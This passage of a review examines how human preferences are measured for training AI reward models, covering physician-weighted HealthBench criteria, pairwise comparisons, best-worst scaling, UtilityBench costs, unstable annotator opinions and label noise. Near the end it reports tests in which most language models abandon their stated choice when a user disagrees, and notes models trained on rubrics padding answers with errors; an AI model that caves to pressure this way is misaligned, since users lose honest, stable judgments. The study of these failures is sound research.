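Whitfill and Slocum collected little evidence on reliability. They report no test in which an annotator valued the same pair twice. Only one annotator valued each pair in the training data, so those data can't show how well annotators agree. On a small separate set, they found a "congruence" of about 67% between annotators, but they don't explain whether this means agreement on the better answer or on the amount. If it means agreement on the better answer, two people choosing at random would agree half the time. They also paid bonuses for congruence, which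 gave annotators a reason to guess what others would say.

### Physicians' points in HealthBench

Experts can reduce errors caused by not knowing how harmful an answer is. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of models' answers about health, physicians decide what a good answer contains and how much each part matters. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a similar Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, a median of 11 each. They gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

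Suppose a physician wrote these criteria for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen:

- warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding (10 points)
- suggests a safer painkiller (6 points)
- advises the user to check with a pharmacist (4 points)
- says that a single dose of ibuprofen is safe (−10 points)

An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points, here 20. An answer that only warns about bleeding scores 10/20, or 0.5. An answer that suggests a safer painkiller and a pharmacist but calls a single dose safe scores (6 + 4 − 10)/20, or 0. If every criterion counted for one point, the safe answer and the dangerous one would tie.

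HealthBench's points are close to utilities because scorers add them up, which treats a 10-point criterion as worth exactly two 5-point ones. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, uses points similarly. An answer loses 5 points for failing one of its safety criteria and 1 for a formatting fault, so that good presentation can't make up for danger. But HealthBench's physicians chose the numbers directly, much as on a rating scale, without a gamble or a payment to show what the numbers mean. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not clearly explaining why some criteria are worth more than others, and warns that different items may follow different standards.

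How scorers combine the points also affects what the scores measure. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official procedure, in which a single conversation can score below 0 and only the final average is limited to between 0 and 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the same rule for HealthBench Professional, a later version. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises every negative score to 0, so a harmful answer scores no lower than a useless one.

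Even HealthBench's official procedure gives every conversation the same maximum score and the same weight in the average, so perfect advice about warfarin counts as much as perfect advice about a blister. HealthBench records how much each part of an answer matters within a conversation, but not how much one conversation matters compared with another. Whitfill and Slocum's argument is about trade-offs between conversations.

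HealthBench's agreement figures measure whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not how many points the criterion deserves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians choosing "met" at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. On a stricter measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. HealthBench's grading model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians.

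Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Developers could therefore reduce some disagreement by giving annotators more context. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how often physicians would contradict their own earlier verdicts.

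*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to testing physicians' priorities. Clinicians wrote their own scoring criteria, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how these criteria ranked the same AI outputs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between clinicians ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across seven experiments. Ignoring ties, this means two clinicians' criteria put a pair of outputs in the same order about 69% to 79% of the time.

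### Do the weights change the result?

If equal weights worked as well, developers would have little reason to ask anyone for weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on investment banking tasks, gives criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10 points according to their importance. Giving every criterion equal points barely changed the ranking of models. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.944, and no model moved more than one place.

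In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that weights made little difference. They trained a small model on health questions and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model scored 37.2% with criteria labelled by importance, from "essential" to "optional", and 38.8% without the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their labels. However, a language model wrote both the criteria and the labels, so the result does not show that physicians' points would be equally unhelpful.

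Model rankings are also a poor test of Whitfill and Slocum's argument. A stronger model tends to do better on both important and unimportant criteria, in which case almost any weights produce the same ranking. Weights matter when a model can gain on one criterion by losing on another, and training presents many such trade-offs. *Eat Your Precision* gives an example.

 

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes how scoring criteria often give many points for including content and only small penalties for errors. Each extra sentence might earn another point, so models trained on them produce padded answers with more mistakes. The paper proposes raising the penalty for an error until it at least cancels what the model could gain by adding material.

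The weight someone assigns to a criterion may also differ from its actual influence in training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) studies systems in which a judging model gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. A criterion's influence is its assigned weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the judge scores a 10-point criterion hesitantly and the gap is 0.3, its influence is 3. A 5-point criterion with a gap of 0.9 has an influence of 4.5, so the order of importance is reversed. Dividing by the gap to correct for this also magnifies the judge's errors when the gap is small. In one test, the correction reduced the share of answer groups that the system ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

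The best evidence that weights help comes from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often weighted criteria picked the answer that six benchmarks mark as better. When GPT-4.1 assigned the weights directly as numbers, accuracy changed by between −1.2% and +1.1% relative to equal weights. When GPT-4.1 compared the criteria in pairs and a formula converted its choices into weights, accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 1.6% to 5.8%. These weights also worked better in training. They raised one small model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 16.7% to 23.5%, compared with 19.1% for equal weights.

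Yang and colleagues' results support giving some improvements more weight than others, but the useful weights came from comparisons rather than from numbers given directly. They used a language model in place of human annotators, and they note that such a model may lack the knowledge needed to judge what matters in healthcare. Neither they nor Gunjal and colleagues tested whether training with the points HealthBench's physicians assigned produces a better model than training with equal points.

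## The case for asking only for comparisons

GPT-4.1 weighted scoring criteria better when it compared them than when it assigned them numbers. Many researchers think people also judge order well and amounts badly. On this view, annotators should only say which answer is better, and a statistical model should estimate by how much.

### From scores to comparisons

Early systems that learned from people took numerical rewards directly. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from people's preferences between behaviours instead. Christiano and colleagues applied this idea on a much larger scale in 2017.

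Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. This was especially true for simulated robots and for new behaviours such as a backflip, which they taught with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They report this as an observation, without figures for the consistency of either.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether perfectly accurate scores would be better for training than comparisons. A computer supplied either the exact reward for a clip or only which of two clips was better. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the reward model struggled to predict them. Even correct scores can therefore be hard to learn from. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better, but there the researchers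 had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. Exact utilities clearly beat comparisons in Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, which used the difference in utility between two answers to the same prompt instead of a total score for each.

Comparisons have since become the norm. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the convention as one annotator choosing between two outputs. Some developers now collect more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators judged 40,476 pairs of answers. Three to five people judged each pair, and they also said how much better the preferred answer was.

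### How choices become amounts

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns a frequency into a difference in score. If annotators choose A over B with probability *p*, then:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

At 75% the odds are 3 to 1, and ln 3 gives the gap of about 1.1 points mentioned earlier.

Comparisons can also be linked. If B beats C 75% of the time too, then A is about 2.2 points above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, which a researcher can check. Chess ratings work similarly, and can predict the result of a game between players who have never met.

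Comparisons can be used to infer how much better one answer is than another because annotators make mistakes. Suppose an annotator's impression of each answer is its true value plus a random error. The errors will often reverse the order of two answers that are close in value, but rarely of two that are far apart. We can therefore estimate the size of the gap from the rate of reversals, in units of the typical error.

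To observe that rate, a developer needs several judgments of the same pair or many linked pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, note that strength is hard to infer when annotators see each comparison only once, as is usual. Most prompts also have only one pair of answers. For example, the HelpSteer3 training data that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* contain 22,756 prompts and 23,463 distinct pairs. A reward model can partly make up for this by treating similar pairs as repeats of the same pair.

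The typical error must also be the same size for every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues show that choice frequencies measure only the gap in value divided by the size of the error. If the gap and the error are both ten times as large on one prompt as on another, people will choose the better answer equally often on each. Annotators who know little about drugs might choose the safe answer about warfarin only 60% of the time, but choose a correctly spelled answer over one with a spelling mistake 95% of the time. Under the formula, the spelling mistake would then count about seven times as much as the dangerous advice.

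The choice of pairs also affects what developers can learn from comparisons. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) studied utilities that are a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as safety and style. They proved that, for many distributions of random pairs, a developer can learn to predict people's choices but can't recover the weights, even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, if the safer answer is also the better written one in every pair, people will make the same choices whatever weight they give to safety. Developers who select the pairs themselves can include some in which the safer answer is worse written, and Ge and colleagues proved that they can then recover the weights efficiently.

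### When trivial and grave improvements look the same

Annotators sometimes click the wrong button or misread an answer, however large the difference in quality between the two answers. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people reply at random 10% of the time. Half of those random replies favour the better option, so under this assumption annotators choose it in at most 95% of comparisons.

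Under this assumption, an improvement worth 5 points would win 94.4% of the time and one worth 50 points would win 95.0%. Telling them apart would take roughly 20,000 judgments of each pair. Correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice could both fall in this range, so Whitfill and Slocum don't accept choice frequencies as a way around their impossibility result.

Asking annotators which of two improvements matters more, instead of asking for numbers, avoids this problem. *ResponseRank* cites a 1955 theorem showing that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine a person's utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

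*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge which of two preferences was stronger. The instructions it gave the model define a strong preference as one where the chosen response is "clearly better", and give the example of a request for a poem about dogs where the rejected poem describes a cat. But a spelling mistake can be more obvious than a dangerous error, so recovering utilities would require asking about consequences.

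### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each reply. An annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that if A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. The two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C.

The simplest score is the share of times annotators pick an item as best minus the share of times they pick it as worst. An item that appears 80 times, with 40 votes for best and 8 for worst, scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1 and depend on the other items in the collection, so adding many better items would lower this one's score.

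Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested best-worst scaling on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Comparing every pair would have taken more than five million judgments, but they needed only 6,414 sets of four. Ten online workers judged each set by picking the most positive and most negative terms. Twenty workers also rated each term from −4 to 4, so both methods used the same number of replies.

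Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeatedly split each method's replies into two random halves, scored every term from each half, and measured how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many replies. Its advantage was much larger on positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where its correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings.

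Individual ratings were also unstable. When workers rated the same term again, a few minutes to a few days later, they gave a different number 37% of the time. These changes averaged 1.27 points on the nine-point scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran this repeat test only for ratings.

The study is good evidence that best-worst scaling produces a more reliable order, especially when developers collect only a few replies per item. But the correlations compare rankings, so they are weaker evidence about whether the distances between scores are right. The study also counts each reply equally, although a worker must read four terms for best-worst scaling and only one for the other method. That difference would matter more for long chatbot answers than for short phrases.

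*You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses language models instead of people for best-worst scaling. A larger project has since applied this approach to the harm that wrong answers could cause.

### UtilityBench

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how bad a wrong answer would be for each of 15,000 questions. Half have a known answer and come from 17 existing tests in areas such as medicine, law and coding. A model should decline to answer the other half, for example because the question lacks necessary information or rests on a false premise.

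Language models made nearly all the judgments. One model first sorted the questions into high, medium and low consequence, and a second reviewed uncertain cases. This rough sorting served only to build 18,750 sets of four questions. Of these sets, 45% contained questions from the same group, 35% combined questions from different groups and 20% were random. For each set, two models chose the questions where a wrong answer would have the greatest and least consequences, assuming that an ordinary adult would rely on the answer. If they disagreed, a third model judged the set, and if there was still no majority, two more expensive models judged it too.

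Lei and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, giving each question a score, η, and then converted the scores into costs:

cost = 2 × e^(η − median η)

On a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, the costs range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a median of 2 and a mean of 5.12.

How far apart the costs are depends on how scores are converted into costs. If judges consider question A graver than question B 75% of the time, the two questions' scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. A reward model would use that difference directly, but the conversion here makes a mistake on A three times as costly as a mistake on B. Lei and colleagues defend this choice by citing the ratios built into the Bradley-Terry model and research on how people perceive magnitudes. The judges' choices alone can't show whether the scores should be read as differences or ratios. More consistent judges would also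 spread the costs further apart, even if their views of the harm stayed the same.

The researchers also chose the median of 2, based on findings that people often feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. This choice strongly affects when a model should answer. Lei and colleagues deduct 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer. If the penalty for a mistake is *L*, a model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (*L* − 2)/(1 + *L*). The table shows this threshold for three penalties, and what it would be if the researchers had set the median at 4 and doubled every penalty.

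| Cost of a mistake | Threshold with median at 2 | Threshold with median at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0% | 40% |
| Mean | 51% | 73% |
| Highest | 97% | 99% |

If the median is 2, a model should always guess on a typical question, but if the median is 4, it should answer only when it is at least 40% sure. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so they can show which mistakes are worse but can't determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

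Lei and colleagues checked the costs against the judgments of 25 master's and doctoral students. They arranged 1,500 of the questions into 1,500 new sets of four and had three students judge each set. The correlation between the students' and the language models' rankings was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement rose as the researchers pooled more judgments from either the students or the models.

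Part of that correlation could come from obvious differences between sources, such as between medical questions and trivia. The researchers therefore shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source 9,999 times, keeping questions with and without an answer separate. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.71, so the students and models also agreed to some extent about individual questions within a source. The test doesn't show how strong that agreement was. It also doesn't check the amounts, since a ranking would be the same whether the worst mistake was rated 10 or 100. The students also may not have been experts in the fields they judged.

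Lei and colleagues used the penalties to test models rather than train them. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%, yet GPT-5 had a slightly higher utility-based score. GPT-5 declined 80% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of the 20 models changed little when the penalty for unnecessary refusals was between 0.5 and 4, but substantially when it was 16 or higher.

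### Recording how much better an answer is

A short scale lets annotators report how strongly they prefer one answer without inventing a number. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) lists statistical models, the earliest from 1970, that accept ties, or "strong" and "mild" preferences. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

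Annotators agreed only moderately on these replies, scoring 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar replies for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. Because the researchers had already removed much of the disagreement, the final figure is weak evidence of how reliably a typical annotator reports strength.

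They then compared several ways to train a reward model on the same answers. One method required a larger gap in score when annotators reported a stronger preference. Another gave stronger preferences more weight, so a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They also trained a model on helpfulness ratings that annotators had given each answer separately. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

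| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, larger gap for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, more weight for stronger preferences | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Ratings did slightly better than any method that used comparisons alone, and combining the two did best, which counts somewhat against asking annotators only for comparisons. However, the differences are small, and RewardBench checks only the order of two answers, so a reward model could score well even with the wrong distances between them. Comparisons also captured some detail that ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

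Counting the three replies as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between them are equal. The replies may also mean different things to different people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company's annotators often reported clear preferences. Another company's annotators, who judged answers in languages other than English, chose "slightly better" more often. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, but the second group's prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

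Khorasani and colleagues tried to separate the strength of a preference from uncertainty about it by estimating the size of the error from each prompt's text. In a test on 800 prompts, with a reward model as judge, their method won 57.7% of comparisons against a version with one fixed error size. They caution that their estimates may reflect the difficulty of the task or flaws in their models instead of annotators' uncertainty.

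Disagreement between annotators can be a better guide to the strength of a preference than the strength they report. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Using the "slight" or "clear" preferences that annotators reported improved accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement among the four improved it by 3.0 points. Their method could use an annotator's reported strengths only when these varied between pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

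Padmakumar and colleagues convert the split of votes between two answers into a number. A 5–5 split counts as 0, a 9–1 split as 0.8 and a unanimous vote as 1. They obtained the votes from a language model because collecting many human votes for each pair would be expensive. Using these numbers raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's preferences from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several acceptable answers. But a vote measures how many people prefer an answer, not how much they care, so correcting a spelling mistake could score 1 if everyone prefers the corrected version.

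### Adding a "reject all" option

Comparisons can't show whether the better of two answers is any good. HelpSteer2-Preference let annotators reply that neither answer was valid, but excluded those replies from training. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) uses those replies to set a zero point.

Their method treats rejection as another option that annotators can choose. Its score is zero, and the score of an answer, *y*, is:

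*r*(*y*) = ln(probability of choosing *y* / probability of rejecting all)

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A, 10% choose B and 30% reject both. A scores ln(60/30), or about 0.7, and B scores ln(10/30), or about −1.1. A positive score means an answer is acceptable. Discarding rejections to balance the data would inflate every score. Removing half of them, for example, would add about 0.7 to each score and make some bad answers look acceptable.

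The formula assumes that a new answer takes votes from all the other options in proportion to their current shares. But a near-copy of A would probably take most of its votes from A and few from rejection. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation. They also assume that annotators' standards vary by prompt and are higher for factual questions than for creative ones, so a score of zero means "just acceptable for this prompt" and can represent different levels of utility on different prompts.

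The zero is useful when a system generates many answers and returns the one with the highest score, because that answer may only be the least bad. In a test using film reviews, Rho and Lee's system, which could decline to answer, returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than the standard method.

A zero point is still not enough to recover the utilities in the warfarin example. Suppose annotators reject an answer when they would rather the model had said "I don't know", and they accept the correct answer 75% of the time, which puts it 1.1 points above zero. For "I don't know" to have a utility of 0.9, the wrong answer must be nine times as far below zero, at −9.9, so annotators would accept it only about once in 20,000 times. If careless clicks raised that to once in 100, the estimated utility of "I don't know" would fall to 0.81, and a model with an 85% chance of being right would answer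 when it should abstain.

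## The case that there is often no settled preference to measure

Some researchers doubt that annotators already have a preference when someone asks for one. Supporters of utilities and supporters of comparisons both assume that they do, although they disagree about what to ask. A person who has never thought about drug interactions can still pick one of two answers about warfarin, or name a price for the better one, and the reply will look like any other in the data.

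This doubt has two sources: research on political surveys and research on how people make decisions.

### Survey answers without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Six people with fixed views and 14 answering at random would produce this result.

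Converse found that answers in the first and second interviews predicted answers in the third equally well. If people's opinions had drifted, the second interview should have predicted better, because it was two years more recent. The results fitted a mixture of people with perfectly stable opinions and people who answered at random. This "black and white" model matched the answers almost exactly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. Converse attributed the poorer match on the other questions to a small group who had genuinely changed sides.

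Badly written questions could also make answers unstable. To check this, Converse looked at people who had expressed concern about an issue without prompting elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as people's party loyalties. The same question therefore worked only for people who cared about the issue. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named these unstable opinions "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay.

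### Preferences built while answering

People can also give unstable answers to questions they think about carefully. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference while they answer instead of reporting one they already had. The main evidence is that two equivalent questions can produce opposite rankings, as when people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. By contrast, a balance that compares two objects and a scale that weighs each separately will agree on which is heavier.

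Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People simplify such decisions, for example by adjusting a number in the question or by choosing the option that is better on the most important feature. Comparing two long chatbot answers on an unfamiliar subject is a similar problem. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about warfarin may prefer the friendlier one if they notice tone first, but prefer the other on another day if they notice its bleeding warning.

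A constructed preference still contains some information, because it responds to real features of the answers. It can also become more stable. Slovic cites market experiments that finally eliminated the contradictions between choices and prices through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An annotator who judges each pair once and never learns what happened to the user gets none of these.

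### Four kinds of annotation

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to AI training data in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, another version of the paper introduced earlier. They divide annotators' replies into four kinds, each with its own warning sign and remedy.

| Kind of reply | What the annotator does | How to recognise it | What developers should do |
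|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no preference but replies because the task requires it | The reply changes when the same item comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | The reply changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret replies cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task, or understands a criterion differently from others | Clear failures get high ratings, or groups apply a criterion differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
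| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude | The reply is stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |

Repeating questions can't detect every problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both could give consistent ratings while measuring different things. Developers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups use the word to discover this.

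Developers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise to average away, while researchers who want AI models to reflect a range of values try to preserve it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both groups should first check whether the replies reflect preferences at all, because both approaches depend on it. If annotators answer at random, averaging many replies produces a precise number that doesn't measure their values. A personal reward model fitted to one annotator's random replies would attribute tastes to that person that they don't have.

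The simplest check is to show annotators some items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable replies in two existing datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced the first, in which 1,500 people rated chatbot replies, often on controversial subjects. They rated each reply on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which corresponds to a score from 1 to 100.

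Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. These made up about 20% of the similar pairs. In 44 of them, the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the two scores differed by an average of 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Of the non-attitudes, 18 were greetings, thanks or other generic exchanges. In one of the constructed preferences, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. A reader could consider that reply either balanced or evasive.

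This classification depends heavily on the researchers' own judgment. All 44 cases failed the same test, so the researchers classified them partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They called 57% of the 44 cases non-attitudes, but they examined only inconsistent cases, so this figure can't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

Some of the repeats may not have come from separate occasions either. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, explains that after the opening turn participants rated two replies from the same model at every turn. If the model produced the same greeting twice, a participant would have seen two identical replies side by side. Someone who thought they had to pick a winner, or who left one marker in the middle of the line, might have scored them 100 and 50, and that gap would reflect a flaw in the task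 rather than a change of mind.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), gives a better test of the effect of wording. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

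| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Almost all annotators rated the harmless question consistently. On the app question, many changed their ratings substantially, but in opposite directions, so the averages barely moved. On the reactor question, the average fell by 15 points, and recruiting more annotators would not correct this shift.

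One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. One version of the app question asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably consider the second riskier. In four other pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm rating. Annotators rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of replies, so most did not rate harm at random.

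Inattention is another possible explanation, but the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues next tested whether inconsistency affects a group's overall judgment. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings are as scattered within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1.

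The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results give a smaller effect. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, while using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts.

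Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret, because the paper does not report how many verdicts would flip if the researchers removed half the annotators at random. Some prompts have average ratings near 50, so a small change in the panel can reverse their verdicts.

"Inconsistent" here means that an annotator's ratings varied across different prompts, since nobody rated the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues chose prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 may be judging both correctly, yet would seem less consistent than someone who gives both 90. Strict annotators have less room to vary because many of their ratings are near the top of the scale, so the measure may explain part of the 13-point difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would produce a better reward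 model.

### Annotators who defended an answer they had rejected

Another experiment, in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, participants had to explain their decision on a new page that showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the answer they had rejected.

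Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call the failure to notice such swaps choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps when they happened.

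The result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than the 9% suggests. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Nine people who never objected during the task later described the swaps in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed and kept quiet.

Wu also never asked anyone to judge the same pair again. The experiment shows that people often accept a false record of their choice, but they might still have made the same choice if asked again. In ordinary annotation, the developer would train on the original click, which the swap did not affect.

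Replacing people with language models does not clearly solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When the models had given no reasons for their choice, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been checking the claim against its explanation.

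Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models given this version of the test, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To study how unreliable choices affect training, Wu took about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, reversed some at random and trained reward models on the altered data. Wu chose the share to reverse, so these figures don't depend on 91% of real labels being wrong.

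The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels contain no information and the model did no better than guessing.

The average gap between the two scores shrank much faster. Reversing about 16% of labels was enough to halve it in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required reversing about 33%.

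The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, A should score about 2.2 points higher. Reversing 10% of the choices at random lowers A's share to 82% and the gap to 1.5 points. Reversing 30% lowers the share to 66% and the gap to 0.7 points. A still has the higher score, so accuracy hardly changes, but the reward model underestimates how much better A is. Like the careless clicks discussed earlier, reversed labels shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

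Errors on close pairs did the most damage. Wu reversed either the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps in score or the 30% with the largest. After the smallest-gap labels were reversed, the smaller reward model disagreed on 40% of pairs with a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% after the largest-gap labels were reversed. Annotators seem most likely to guess on close pairs, so random reversals may understate the harm that guessing does.

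Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and graded the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed did no better than random picking. Its own scores for its picks still rose as the number of answers grew, because the highest score in a set tends to rise as the set gets larger. A developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

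### When 75% is a weak preference

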